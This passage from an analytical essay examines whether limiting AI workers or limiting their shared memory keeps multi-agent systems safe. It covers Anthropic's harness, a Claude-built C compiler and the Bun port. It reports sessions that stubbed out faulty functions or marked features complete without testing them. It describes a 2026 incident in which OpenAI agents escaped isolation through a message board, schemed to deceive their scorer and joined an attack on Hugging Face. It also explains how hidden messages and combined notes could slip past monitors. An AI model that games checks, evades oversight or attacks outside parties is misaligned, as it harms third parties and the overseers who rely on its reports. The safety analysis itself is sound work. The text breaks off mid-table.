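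The note in Delethink is ordinary text, but a note can also be a block of numbers. In *Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States* (2026), a model also processes its text in chunks. It writes thoughts in plain language, and another part of the system compresses them into a fixed-size block of numbers for the next chunk. A supervisor could read the thoughts but not the compressed version. The model also keeps its internal record of earlier chunks, so it carries forward more than the block of numbers.

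### One move per worker

Delethink lets each worker do thousands of tokens of reasoning. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) gives each worker much less to do, almost as little as Turing's clerk, who does a single step per sitting. The task is the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks of different sizes from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves.

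Each worker was a single call to gpt-4.1-mini, a fairly small OpenAI model. It received the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks, and replied with one move and the resulting position. The software then put these into the next worker's prompt. In earlier experiments, models that had to produce the whole list of moves usually solved the puzzle with five or six disks, at most 63 moves, and almost always failed with more.

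Workers still make mistakes when the task is split between them. Each one starts from the position it receives, so a single wrong position spoils the solution. If each worker is right 99.9 per cent of the time, the chance of no error falls from about 37 per cent over 1,000 moves to about 1 in 22,000 over 10,000. For the full puzzle, it is less than 1 in 10^455.

Meyerson and colleagues therefore had several workers answer the same prompt separately. The software kept asking until one answer was *k* votes ahead of every other. If each reply is right with probability *p*, and all the wrong replies agree with one another, the chance that the right answer wins is

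*p*^*k* / (*p*^*k* + (1 − *p*)^*k*).

For *p* = 0.999, this gives:

| Lead needed to win | Chance of a wrong decision per move | Chance of no error in 1,000 moves | Chance of no error in 1,048,575 moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 vote | 1 in 1,000 | 37% | practically zero |
| 2 votes | about 1 in 998,000 | 99.9% | 35% |
| 3 votes | about 1 in 997 million | 99.9999% | 99.9% |

A lead of three takes barely more than three votes per move, because the workers nearly always agree. For a 90 per cent chance of finishing the whole puzzle, workers who are right only nine times in ten need a lead of eight, which takes about ten votes per move. Workers who are right six times in ten need a lead of 40 and about 200 votes per move.

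Meyerson and colleagues used a lead of three and solved the puzzle without error in more than 3.1 million calls, at least three for every move. A more expensive reasoning model would have cost more in total even if it had never made a mistake, and they calculated that the small model saved them thousands of dollars.

Voting works best on short pieces of work. If each worker made 10,000 moves before a vote, only about one reply in 22,000 would be entirely right, so the software would have to collect a very large number of replies before any two agreed. The cost grows exponentially with the number of moves per worker, according to the paper's formula.

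### When voting fails

The formula assumes that workers make their mistakes independently. If a position misleads most of them in the same way, more votes make the wrong move more likely to win. Suppose 60 per cent of replies give the same wrong move and 40 per cent give the right one. If a move needs a lead of three votes to win, the right move wins only about 23 per cent of the time, and it wins even less often if the required lead is longer. One such position among a million would probably ruin the whole solution.

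A trial on 10,000 random positions gave no sign of this problem, since two runs of the model never failed at the same position. In the full puzzle, the workers went wrong much more often than usual at a few positions, the worst of which took 18 votes. The prompt listed the disks on each peg from bottom to top, and one peg had disk 14 at the bottom and disk 2 at the top. Some workers mistook disk 14 for the top disk and concluded they could put disk 13 on it.

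The right answer won the vote, perhaps partly by luck. In the samples that Meyerson and colleagues print, two wrong replies chose the same illegal move but wrote down different positions afterwards. The software counted them as separate answers, which split the wrong votes.

To reduce shared errors, the software also threw out replies that were longer than 750 tokens or badly formatted. Roughly one in ten replies longer than about 700 tokens was wrong. Some of these workers had misread the position early on and then argued in circles. Throwing out suspicious replies reduced the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong, which mattered more than the small improvement in average accuracy.

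The result is about carrying out a plan, since every prompt contained a complete strategy, which was to move the smallest disk clockwise on every other turn and make the only legal move with another disk in between. As with Schuurmans's prompts, the model only had to apply a rule. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledged this, and also tried letting workers decide how to divide up a task. On multiplication, workers who voted on both the division and the answers got every 5-digit problem right and about 95 per cent of the 6-digit ones. Unlike most research problems, though, multiplication has well-known ways of dividing it up.

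### Keeping the text outside the model

The model in Delethink cannot look up text that the software has deleted. The system in *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) instead keeps everything, starting with the user's text, which may be millions of tokens long and is stored as a variable in a running Python program. The main model, GPT-5, at first receives only basic facts about the text, such as its length and opening words. It then writes code that cuts the text into pieces and sends them to GPT-5-mini, a smaller model. Each call to GPT-5-mini answers one question about its piece and retains nothing, and the code saves the answers in more variables.

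A variable name works much like a pointer in strong HCH, because the main model can use it to pass on a whole book without reading it. The main model is less strictly bounded than the helpers, because it keeps a history of its code and shortened versions of the output until the task is finished.

Zhang and colleagues compared this system with GPT-5 reading the text directly, and with an agent that summarises its context whenever it gets full. They also tried the variables without any helpers. The table gives scores in per cent, with the average cost of a task in dollars:

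| | Questions about code | Questions across 1,000 documents | Labelling and counting entries | Comparing pairs of entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text in GPT-5's context | 24.0 ($0.13) | 0 (text too long) | 44.0 ($0.14) | 0.1 ($0.16) |
| Repeated summaries | 58.0 ($1.31) | 70.5 ($0.57) | 46.0 ($0.13) | 0.1 ($0.13) |
| Variables, no helpers | 58.0 ($0.18) | 88.0 ($0.44) | 36.0 ($0.37) | 43.9 ($0.69) |
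| Variables and helpers | 62.0 ($0.11) | 91.3 ($0.99) | 56.0 ($0.43) | 58.0 ($0.33) |

On the 1,000 documents, most of the gain came from the store. The system scored 88 per cent without helpers, and adding them raised the score by about three points while doubling the cost. An ordinary coding agent that could search the documents in a file scored 94 per cent. The comparison with summaries is less fair than it looks, because the summaries came from a much weaker model, GPT-5-nano, chosen to save money.

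Helpers mattered more when nearly every line needed some judgment. The main model can label thousands of entries by sending each one to a helper, but without helpers it has to rely on matching keywords. The texts in the last two columns are short enough for GPT-5 to read whole, so it scores low on pairs because there are too many to compare in one pass, not simply because it runs out of space.

Costs varied widely between runs. A typical run cost less than giving GPT-5 the text directly, but a few runs in which the system struggled to find an answer pushed the average above that. When helpers could call helpers of their own, GPT-5's score on pairs rose to as much as 76 per cent. With another model, Qwen3-Coder, an extra level of helpers cut the score on labelling from 48 to 26 per cent. Zhang and colleagues attribute such declines to frequent mistakes in Qwen3-Coder's code, which each additional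 level gave it more chances to make.

Helpers are little use to a model that doesn't know how to divide the work. On a set of long reasoning problems, GPT-5.2 scored 38.7 per cent alone and 50.6 per cent with variables and helpers. Its score fell from 26 to 5.6 per cent in mathematics but rose from 36.6 to 93 per cent in chess. When Zhang and colleagues added hints on how to split the problems, the mathematics score rose to 32 per cent and the overall score to 65.6 per cent. The relay participant also did best when someone else had already worked out the next step.

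The term "recursive language model" can also refer to the stricter design by Yang and colleagues, which *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) discusses. In that design, a call could not save a variable for a later call to use.

### Which tasks hand over cheaply

The easiest tasks to hand over are those in which a newcomer needs very little information, however long the work has been going on. In the Towers of Hanoi, 20 disks have 3²⁰ legal positions, about 3.5 billion, so 32 bits are enough to record the current position, no matter how many moves have been made. Competition mathematics needs more, but ten pages of recent reasoning were usually enough. A crossword gets harder to hand over as it fills up, because each new word has to fit the old ones. Finding a bug can require reading the entire program, and Aghajohari and colleagues accept that their method could never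 work for looking up facts in a long text, where any part may turn out to matter.

Workers also need a way to check a piece of work before passing it on. Counting votes is easy for moves in a puzzle, because two workers' moves either match or they don't, but the notes two programmers write in ten minutes will hardly ever match word for word. Meyerson and colleagues suggest that a language model could judge whether two answers mean the same thing, but that model would make mistakes too. In Ought's relay, the website checked only the final answer, so it could show 41 players that something was wrong but not which line to fix.

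The relay's inventor guessed that building the visible part of an app would take less than twice as long if split into ten-minute pieces, because the next job is usually obvious. He doubted that any number of copies of himself, working in ten-minute turns, could translate a complicated English sentence into idiomatic French. Such a task may need one person to learn a great deal and use all of it at once. Giving bounded workers longer shifts or more to read and write could help, but either change makes them more like the long-running agent they were meant to replace.

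## AI agents that share files and message boards

Many of the AI agents that developers called long-running in 2025 and 2026 were series of sessions that could last for weeks in total, though no single session did. Each session starts with an empty context and ends when the model finishes its piece of work or runs out of room in the context. Only what the model wrote to files remains after the session ends.

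Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (2025) compares a long-running agent to a software project whose engineers work in shifts and arrive with no memory of the shift before. According to Anthropic, most complex projects don't fit into one context window, so each session needs a way to hand its work over to the next.

### What a session reads and what it leaves behind

Anthropic's method begins with a session that only prepares the files. Seven Mental's *Effective Harnesses for Long-Running Agents*, a set of notes on the post, lists them: a script that starts the project up, a progress file, and a list of more than 200 features that the finished software should have. This session also makes the first entry in git, a program that records successive versions of a project's files. Every later session then follows the same routine:

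1. It reads the progress file and git's record of earlier changes to find out where the work stands.
2. It picks one feature from the list and builds it.
3. It tests the feature with a tool that operates a web browser.
4. It saves its changes in git and marks the feature as passing.

A session may change only the marks in the feature list, not the descriptions. The list is in JSON, a strict data format, because models are less likely to make stray edits to JSON than to ordinary text. The rule limits what a session may record in the list to a yes or no for each feature, but the session can still write anything in the code.

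The routine addresses specific failures. Another summary of the post, also called *Effective Harnesses for Long-Running Agents*, describes sessions in which the agent tried to do too much at once and ran out of context halfway, leaving broken code and no explanation. In later sessions, the agent saw how much already existed and declared the whole project finished. In others, it marked features as complete without testing them properly. ZenML's *Long-Running Agent Harness for Multi-Context Software Development* adds that agents repeated work from earlier sessions. The feature list gives every session a small, separate task, the kind that had helped in Ought's relay.

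Anthropic has also cut sessions short on purpose, to improve performance rather than safety. According to Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up its work too early as it approached its context limit, so the developers added resets that gave it a fresh context. Anthropic warns that such design choices become outdated as models improve, so later agents may not need the resets.

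### Sixteen agents and one compiler

*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (February 2026) describes how Carlini, an Anthropic researcher, had 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 write a C compiler in parallel. A C compiler is a program that translates C code into instructions for a processor. Whenever a session ended, a loop started another in a clean environment with the same prompt. The prompt told the model to break the problem into small pieces, keep track of its work and decide what to do next. A new session could therefore learn what its predecessors had done only from the shared files.

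Carlini told the agents to keep detailed introductory documents and progress files, and to update them often. An agent stuck on a bug would often keep a list of failed approaches and remaining tasks. He also designed the tests to limit how much a newcomer had to read. They printed a few lines at most and sent the rest to a log, with each error and its cause on a single line so that an agent could search for errors without reading all of it.

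No agent was in charge, and the agents could communicate only through the files. To claim a task, an agent wrote a small text file with the task's name in a shared folder. If two agents claimed the same task, git forced the second to choose another. When an agent finished, it fetched the others' changes, merged them with its own, uploaded the result and deleted its claim. The same kind of locking keeps two workers from adding 1 to the same number at once.

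The claims worked well while there were hundreds of failing tests, since each agent could take a different one. They stopped working when the agents tried to compile the Linux kernel, because this was one huge task. All the agents ran into the same bug, fixed it separately and overwrote one another's changes. Carlini solved the problem by compiling most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC, an established compiler, and the rest with Claude's compiler. If the resulting kernel failed, the fault had to involve the files Claude's compiler had handled, so different agents could look for different bugs. The agents had a shared store and a lock throughout, but a person had to find a way to divide the work.

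The result was a compiler of 100,000 lines that can build a working Linux for three types of processor and passes 99 per cent of most test suites. It still relies on GCC for one early stage of starting Linux on PCs, and the code it produces is less efficient than the code GCC produces with all its optimisations turned off. Towards the end of the project, new features often broke old ones. Carlini added automatic checks to prevent this, but when he tried to remove the remaining limitations, the changes still often broke working features.

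Carlini reported these figures himself. The code is public, and Chris Lattner, who created the widely used compiler system LLVM, has reviewed it. Willison (2026), in *The Claude C Compiler*, reports that Lattner was generally impressed. A review can't confirm how many sessions the code took to write or how much Carlini helped.

### The handover files in the Bun port

*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes a larger project with much more preparation. Bun is a toolkit for running JavaScript programs. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wanted to move its 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig to Rust, which automatically rules out many memory errors. He used about 50 workflows, each a loop that assigns tasks to Claude sessions, and about 64 sessions ran at once at the peak. The figures are Sumner's own, and he works for Anthropic, which owns Bun.

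Most of the handover material existed before the sessions began translating. Sumner spent three hours discussing with Claude how to express Bun's Zig patterns in Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a guide called PORTING.md. A workflow then worked out how long the memory for each data field in the program had to stay in use, and recorded the answers in a table called LIFETIMES.tsv. The sessions that translated the 1,448 files could look up these decisions instead of working them out again.

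Later the to-do list came from the Rust compiler. It found about 16,000 errors in the translated code, and the workflow saved them to files and divided them among the 64 sessions. After that, the list came from failing tests. A session that fixed an error didn't have to record the fix, because the error would be missing from the next list. This protects later workers from a false report that a task is finished, but only when the compiler or the tests can detect the fault. Some sessions removed compiler errors by replacing the faulty functions with empty ones, until Sumner told the reviewing sessions to reject such workarounds.

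One session wrote each change, two others reviewed it for faults, and another applied their corrections. The reviewers saw only the change, without the writer's reasoning, and had instructions to assume it was wrong. Sumner thought that a session would be biased towards accepting code it had written. The project therefore combined a large shared store with some of the isolation of factored cognition.

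The agents still interfered with one another's work. About two minutes into the full translation, one agent ran a git command that sets aside all unsaved changes in a folder, another ran the command that restores them, and then came a command that discards them. Git preserves every saved version, much as unchanging data preserves earlier versions in HCH with pointers, but these changes had not yet been saved as a version. Sumner banned every git command except those that save a specific file. A separate copy of the project for each agent would have filled the disk, so he divided the agents among four copies.

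He counted 19 faults that the port introduced, all since fixed. One of them was a failed handover. The original code set the size of a block of memory to 2,048. The translated code set it to 64 as a temporary value, with a comment that a later phase would supply the proper one. That phase never made the change, so Bun could store only 270,272 long filenames instead of 8.4 million, and it crashed on some real projects that exceeded the limit. The comment was in the store, but evidently no later session had the job of acting on it.

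| | C compiler | Bun port |
|---|---|---|
| Code | 100,000 new lines | 535,496 lines to translate |
| Duration | two weeks | 11 days |
| Agents at once | 16 | about 64 at the peak |
| Tokens the models wrote | 140 million | 690 million |
| Cost | just under $20,000 | about $165,000 |

Carlini's agents took nearly 2,000 sessions, each averaging about 70,000 tokens written and about 50 lines of the finished compiler. In the Bun port, the models read about 113 tokens for every one they wrote. Much of what they read was text the same session had already processed at an earlier step, so the ratio doesn't measure how many tokens the handovers used. Neither Carlini nor Sumner gives a separate figure for the handovers.

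Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year. But he was himself a long-running part of the system, since he watched the workflows for most of the 11 days and changed their instructions when something went wrong.

### A message board that OpenAI did not plan

In July 2026, agents at OpenAI created a shared store. OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, and it launched tens of thousands of agents that it meant to keep isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of these later joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

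These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a research non-profit, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI, with access to the board's messages and about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning. OpenAI did not pay them, but it could remove non-public information from their report.

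On the first evening, agents used the board largely for questions and requests. Within three hours of the first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. After that, they mostly shared findings and ideas, especially about ways to cheat the automatic scoring of their tests. OpenAI had unintentionally given many of them tasks that nobody could solve in the intended way. OpenAI says in its technical report on the incident that no model has ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. These made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

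The agents also kept shared tools and files there. They used words such as HOLD, VETO and STOP to avoid disrupting one another's work, much as Carlini's agents used claim files. They still sometimes came into conflict. By the afternoon of 11 July, about 60 per cent of the messages and files were about the attack on Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues think the agents' main motive was to find out how the scoring worked.

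### Work that passed from one agent to another

The clearest case of one agent continuing another's work came about ten hours after the board began. A new agent said it had the same task as the agent that had started the board, with a much larger budget left, and asked for the older agent's full notes. The older agent reasoned that the new agent could take over its research, and posted a file of its findings and current projects. After reading the file, the new agent decided not to inspect a piece of code because the older agent had already done so.

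The successor then organised much of the work on the board and sent out hundreds of assignments, roughly a tenth of all those made while it was active. Agents that received them often passed parts on to others. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that originated with the successor.

The handover also passed on a mistake. By then the agents had found a shortcut that gave them the answer to any of their tasks, but they believed the scorer would read their records and disqualify any answer they hadn't reached in the intended way. The older agent told its successor this. Wijk and colleagues understand that OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so the agents could have got full marks by submitting the answers they had. Instead, they spent days looking for ways to deceive the scorer. Their belief came from a published paper about the test. Some agents might have reached it without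 the board, but every newcomer got it from the board.

Agents also shared other work in smaller pieces. On 11 July one agent discovered something about Hugging Face's systems, and another reproduced the finding and posted it on the board. Hundreds of agents then stopped what they were doing to build on it. Some agents also ran experiments likely to ruin their own chances so that the rest could learn from the results. Recruiters looked for agents with little budget left and persuaded them to volunteer, since an agent that had almost finished could still contribute something for others to use after it stopped.

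An agent could also use the board to recover what it had forgotten. If the system reset an agent's working environment, the agent's memory went back to an earlier state but its messages on the board remained, so it could read them as Turing's clerk reads the note he left himself.

The agents adopted one another's aims as well as sharing information. In HCH, a worker gets her task only from her parent, whereas these agents accepted assignments from agents they had no connection with. Of 533 agents active on the board around the time of the attack, more than 90 per cent soon joined it, although they recognised that it was outside their tasks. Wijk and colleagues suggest that the agents may have treated requests on the board as instructions. One researcher told them that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain settings, which might explain this behaviour, but Wijk and colleagues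 did not investigate that possibility.

Early on 12 July a large share of the agents stopped at once, probably because something outside them ended their runs. By then, the attack's eleven most important coordinators were all gone. Their messages were still on the board, but activity fell sharply. The loss of the coordinators is only one possible reason for the drop, since the attack had also produced little that helped with the scoring, and Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July. Unlike the sessions in Carlini's loop, which were always replaced when they ended, these agents had no replacements.

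### From private notes to a shared board

OpenAI traces the behaviour to the models' training. Some agents had left notes in shared infrastructure, "often as a form of external memory", or to test the system. Other agents found these notes, sometimes concluded that they were not alone, and began to use the same place to collaborate. On 12 May, for example, an agent that lacked a file left a message asking any other agent that found the file to upload it. A note that an agent writes only for itself can therefore become a message to other agents if they can see it.

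On 6 July OpenAI replaced the service that held the messages, which erased them all. Within two days the agents had started leaving messages again. OpenAI had trained the model behind most of the activity while an earlier board existed, and the training had in rare cases reinforced the model's use of improvised channels. OpenAI thinks this probably made the idea of a message board more obvious to the model.

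Erasing the store removed the messages but not what the model had learned from training. Unlike Turing's clerk, whose rules stay fixed, a model that keeps training on its own runs can carry a habit in its weights from one group of workers to the next. If training changes the weights between groups, any limit on how much later workers can learn from earlier ones must include the weights as part of the store.

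Besides the main board, the agents used another board that had appeared about five hours earlier, and they exchanged files through outside services. Wijk and colleagues think these other channels carried only a small part of the communication, but anyone who wanted to cut off the agents' shared memory would have had to find them all.

### No run without the store

The July agents ran much longer than HCH's fifteen-minute workers. Many ran for several days, and most of the records that Wijk and colleagues examined were very long, often many millions of tokens. Each agent was already long-running, so the incident shows what such agents do when they combine their memories, but not that small workers with a memory store would do the same.

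The coding sessions are closer to bounded workers, because each one starts with no memory of the last. But a session can write 70,000 tokens, while a worker in Delethink writes at most about 8,000. A session can also open any file in the project, whereas a worker in weak HCH sees only her own question. The quality of the workers mattered too. Carlini had given the same project to earlier Claude models, and the best of them, Opus 4.5, produced a compiler that passed large test suites but could not compile any large real program. If Opus 4.5 had the same kind of shared files, the files did not cause this failure.

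Wijk and colleagues believe the July agents reached some milestones together that even a very long-lived agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. But they say this is hard to know without further experiments, and that some of the coordination may have distracted the agents more than it helped. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the incident, to analyse the records, and they worry that it may have made the agents' coordination look more impressive than it was.

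Experiments that cause an agent to fail its own task are an exception, because an agent working alone would have had no later attempt to use the result in.

Nobody ran the same agents without the board, and comparing them with the agents that never found it would be misleading. OpenAI found that agents were more likely to take part if they had harder tasks or did more reasoning, so the two groups differed before any agent read a message. A fair test would give the same model the same tasks and the same number of tokens, once with the shared files and once without, much as Aghajohari and colleagues compared reasoning in chunks with reasoning in a single context. For the coding projects, the test would also need a run in which one agent kept everything in its own context, if the work could be made small enough to fit.

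## Whether safety rests on limiting the memory or limiting the worker

Nobody has rerun the July agents without their message board, so the choice between limiting the workers and limiting the memory still depends partly on argument. The case for limiting the memory has four steps:

1. Bounded workers seem safe because none of them lasts long enough to form a long plan and follow it.
2. Bounded workers with an unlimited read-write store can together carry out any computation, and forming and following a long plan is a computation.
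3. Limits on the workers therefore do not rule out a long plan.
4. If some limit does rule it out, it must be a limit on the memory.

Turing's proof and its modern versions establish the second step, and the third follows from it. The fourth is too strong, because a system that can call only ten workers in total cannot carry out a plan that needs a thousand, however much memory it has. Christiano's budget for meta-execution is a limit of this kind. But it also prevents the system from finishing a legitimate task of that length, and long tasks were the reason for using so many workers.

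Developers could also leave the memory unrestricted and block dangerous actions, whoever planned them. According to *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, a post from the UK government's AI Security Institute, experts disagree about whether watching and restricting what an AI system does will be enough to prevent harm.

### Aims that a worker brings with her

The first step is true of plans that workers make during the task, but a worker may arrive with an aim. A commenter on a survey of Christiano's programme argued that HCH is an agent, not a tool, because the person it copies is an agent. Suppose this person knows that the answer "42" will save the world and that any other answer will doom it. If someone asks HCH for the capital of France, it will answer "42", because every copy would rather save the world than answer the question. The copies don't need a shared store to agree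 on this answer, since they all start with the same values and knowledge.

The survey's author replied that a meek research assistant, one that works on whatever people ask, would be enough. The commenter pointed out that the reason for trusting HCH was that it does what the person would do. A meek version would have to act differently from the person whenever the person would rather not do the task, so that reason would no longer apply.

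Trained models could have a similar problem. Training might leave a model with a habit of skipping one security check whenever it writes code that handles passwords. A thousand copies that never communicated would all introduce the same vulnerability. Clearing the memory would not remove the habit, so the developers would have to find it by testing or examining the model.

Without memory, however, the copies cannot adapt. If the developers find a way to catch the missing check after a hundred copies have finished, the other 900 won't know and will go on skipping it. A limit on memory therefore restricts plans that depend on what has happened since the task began, but not habits that the workers share from the start. Drexler's proposal to restart tools from a checkpoint has the same weakness, because the restart preserves whatever was in the checkpoint.

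### How many workers have to cooperate

The proof of equivalence shows that some set of rules would make the workers behave like a given agent. Trained workers have no obvious reason to follow those rules, and the simulation can go wrong if even one worker breaks them. A harmful plan might therefore seem to need every worker to cooperate.

One critic of Christiano's scheme argued that the workers could cooperate without knowing it. If good people operate the parts of a Turing machine and none of them understands the whole, their goodness does not carry over to what the machine does. Letting them write a different symbol when they thought it right would not help, because they couldn't tell which symbols mattered. The critic imagined a team whose members each live for one day, start out knowing only arithmetic and can learn algebra by the evening, and did not see how this team could invent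 an advanced method for training neural networks unless its members were running a program they didn't understand that was smarter than they were.

Christiano agreed that well-meaning workers can carry out a harmful computation. But he argued that harmful aims come from specific optimisation pressures in a system. He hoped to start with weak agents free of such pressures and combine them without adding any. He thought the real disagreement was about how well people can split up thinking, and he wanted to settle it with experiments on simple tasks. Ought's relays tested how well people can split up a task, but not whether a harmful aim can emerge when they do.

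The number of workers who have to cooperate also depends on the memory. Suppose each of 1,000 workers has a 1 per cent chance of going along with a harmful note, independently of the others. If the note survives only when every worker copies it out for the next, the chance that it reaches the end is 1 in 10²⁰⁰⁰. If the note stays in the store and needs only one willing reader, the chance that there is at least one is 99.996 per cent. A plan with several steps needs several willing readers, but there will be about ten among the thousand. The objection that every worker must cooperate is therefore strong when a note passes from hand to hand, but much weaker when the store is lasting.

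Copies of one model share the same weights, so if one copy would go along with a note, most of the others probably would too, at least in similar circumstances. In the July incident, nearly all the agents then active on the board joined the attack.

Training could make workers more likely to cooperate. The model in Delethink learned to write notes that its successors could use, although its training rewarded only the final answer. Such training would favour any other cooperative habit that raised the score, including one the developers didn't want. This is concerning, but there is no published case in which it led bounded workers to carry out a harmful plan together.

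A plan may also degrade as it passes through many careless summaries. A reader of the survey doubted that this would stop every bad influence. The reader thought the patterns most likely to last in HCH are those that people's own inclinations lead them to restore when they receive a slightly distorted version. Such a pattern would look like an exaggerated form of ordinary human nature. By the same reasoning, a written instruction for AI workers to avoid interruptions might survive much careless copying, because many workers would think it sensible anyway.

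### Reasoning that has to pass through text

A limit on the worker restricts how much she can work out before writing anything down. In a standard language model, each token takes one pass through a fixed number of layers. To send a result from the last layer back to the first, the model has to write a token and then read it.

Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, propose a way to measure this limit. They break a model's computation into simple operations on at most two numbers each. The opaque serial depth is the length of the longest chain of these operations that doesn't pass through anything people can read. Adding eight numbers takes seven additions but has a depth of three, because four additions can happen at once, then two, then the last one.

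Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate a depth of at most 4,490 for Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, and at most 11,662 for the 27B version. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, allow more complicated operations and find a depth of at most 1,954 for Gemma 3 1B, so the two papers' figures are not comparable.

Both papers conclude that a memory of readable text leaves the opaque depth unchanged. A thousand workers who pass on written notes have the same opaque depth as one worker, because every result passed between workers has to appear in a note. If the memory instead consists of activations, the numbers that pass between a model's layers, each worker can continue the hidden computation from where the last one stopped. If 1,000 workers each add one pass with a depth of 4,490, the longest chain grows to about 4.5 million operations, and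 none of the intermediate results appears as text. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call the depth unbounded in this case, because the design of the model doesn't limit how many workers can add to the chain.

Sheffield and colleagues expect the depth of standard models to grow slowly, doubling every three to four years on current trends. They argue that the most worrying secret actions an AI system could take, such as running unauthorised copies of itself inside the company that built it, seem to need a lot of step-by-step planning. A model with low opaque depth would have to do this planning in writing. They present this partly as a hope, and accept that some harmful actions need little planning.

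An agent that reasons in text for a month has about the same opaque depth as a worker that writes one line, so the restriction has almost nothing to do with how long a worker runs. This is a good argument for keeping the memory in text and limiting how much a model can compute between one token and the next, but not for stopping each worker after fifteen minutes.

### Whether people can read what the workers write

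A low opaque depth guarantees that long reasoning passes through text, but not that anyone can understand the text. Sheffield and colleagues count a model's tokens as readable if the model first learned to predict human writing and nobody has since repurposed the tokens to encode another kind of data. They chose this rule so that developers can calculate the depth before training begins. The measure therefore stays the same even if ordinary training later turns the model's reasoning into gibberish. Brown-Cohen and colleagues add that even a clear note records only what a model is working with at one moment, and may leave out how the model reached it.

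The evidence from 2025 was fairly encouraging. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe tests by Emmons and colleagues and by Deng and colleagues, who gave models tasks that they could do well only by reasoning in writing. The models struggled to hide what they were doing from a monitor that read the reasoning. But Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect that developers could train a model to hide messages in its text, since such messages can in theory be undetectable.

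*Loss of Oversight*, a 2026 UK AISI report by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, draws on interviews with 25 experts and describes more than twenty ways oversight could get worse. In a personal comment on the report, Taylor writes that people can usually catch AI systems that deliberately do bad things, for instance by reading their reasoning or because the systems admit it. He also thinks oversight may be unusually easy now.

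One reason for this caution is a report by Sheffield and colleagues that people can learn substantially less from the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, than from that of OpenAI's earlier models. The cause is unclear, but they think greater depth may have contributed, and that Astra could be two or three times as deep as its predecessors. OpenAI's chief scientist has said only that the depth of its current models is within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

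One way to check for hidden messages is to have another system reword each note before the next worker reads it. If the workers do just as well afterwards, they probably weren't relying on anything hidden in the wording. Sheffield and colleagues note that constant rewording would take a lot of computation for a single agent, because it could no longer reuse the work stored for the earlier text. This matters less for a relay, since each worker starts with an empty context and has to process the whole note anyway.

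Short shifts have some safety value even when the memory is large, provided that something rewrites or checks the note at each handover. If the system rewrites the text only occasionally, a model can reason in a hidden code for a long time and then state its conclusion in plain words, which the rewriting preserves. A worker that writes 8,000 tokens has much more room to do this than one that makes a single move in the Towers of Hanoi.

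Such tests have had mixed results. According to Sheffield and colleagues, von Recum and colleagues (2026) found that rewording a model's reasoning can moderately worsen its performance, partly because the rewording removes expressions of doubt. But Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview suggest that models can learn about as much from reworded reasoning as from the original. No test of average performance can rule out a hidden message that a model uses only once, at an important moment.

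### Reading a store that keeps growing

Even plain English is hard to check when there is a lot of it. Spending one minute on each of the July agents' 70,000 messages and files would take one person almost 1,200 hours, or about seven months of full-time work.

Reviewing every note might still not be enough, because notes that are harmless separately can be dangerous together. Suppose one worker writes that the nightly backup runs with administrator rights, another that nobody reviews changes to the backup script at weekends, and a third that the script can download files from outside. Each note would be useful to an honest engineer, but a worker who reads all three knows most of what she needs for a break-in. Ought warns that workers can act sensibly on what they see while the whole computation fails, and this applies to reviewers too.

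A reviewer who reads one note at a time and keeps nothing cannot find such combinations. Among 10,000 notes there are about 167 billion sets of three, so checking every set separately is not realistic. The reviewer needs to remember what she has read and have some idea what to look for. The developers then have a long-running monitor that sees the whole store, even if they avoided a long-running worker.

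Taylor notes that developers increasingly use AI systems as monitors, so anything that makes those systems less reliable also weakens oversight. Sheffield and colleagues describe a dilemma about which model should do the rewriting, which also applies to monitors. A weak model may miss something important, while a copy of the suspected model may be able to notice it but have a reason not to report it.

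A smaller store would make this work easier. It would also make it harder to keep a plan in memory, but only if the developers have counted every place where the workers can leave information.

### Counting what passes between workers

If each of 1,000 workers in a line may pass on a note of 200 tokens, the amount of information each note can carry depends on the size of the vocabulary. An example model in Brown-Cohen and colleagues' paper has a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens, so one token can carry log₂ 151,936, or about 17 bits, and a note can carry about 3,400 bits.

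If each note replaces the one before, and nothing else lasts, the final worker can learn at most 3,400 bits about what the others did. The same counting argument limits the clerks when their paper runs out. If the system keeps all 999 notes and lets her read them, she can draw on 3.4 million bits. Every worker obeys the same 200-token rule in both cases, so limiting what each worker writes is no substitute for limiting what the system keeps.

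The survey of Christiano's programme considered answers of 280 characters, which seem too short to change anyone's view of the world. The commenter who called HCH an agent replied that the first answer only has to persuade the reader to ask another question, since later answers can continue the persuasion.

Even 3,400 bits can hold a short plan. That is roughly 150 words of English, enough for a worker to write an address, a password and what to do with them. Christiano guessed that 10⁸ possible inputs would be safe, which is less than 27 bits, or under two tokens. He was worried about messages that corrupt their readers, so his limit may be stricter than necessary for preventing long plans. Still, 3,400 bits sounds like a tight limit, but it is more than 100 times the one he tried to justify.

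The notes are also only one of the channels between workers. The table gives an upper limit for each of several, using 17 bits for a token and 16 bits for each number in a model:

| Channel | Example | The most it can carry |
|---|---|---|
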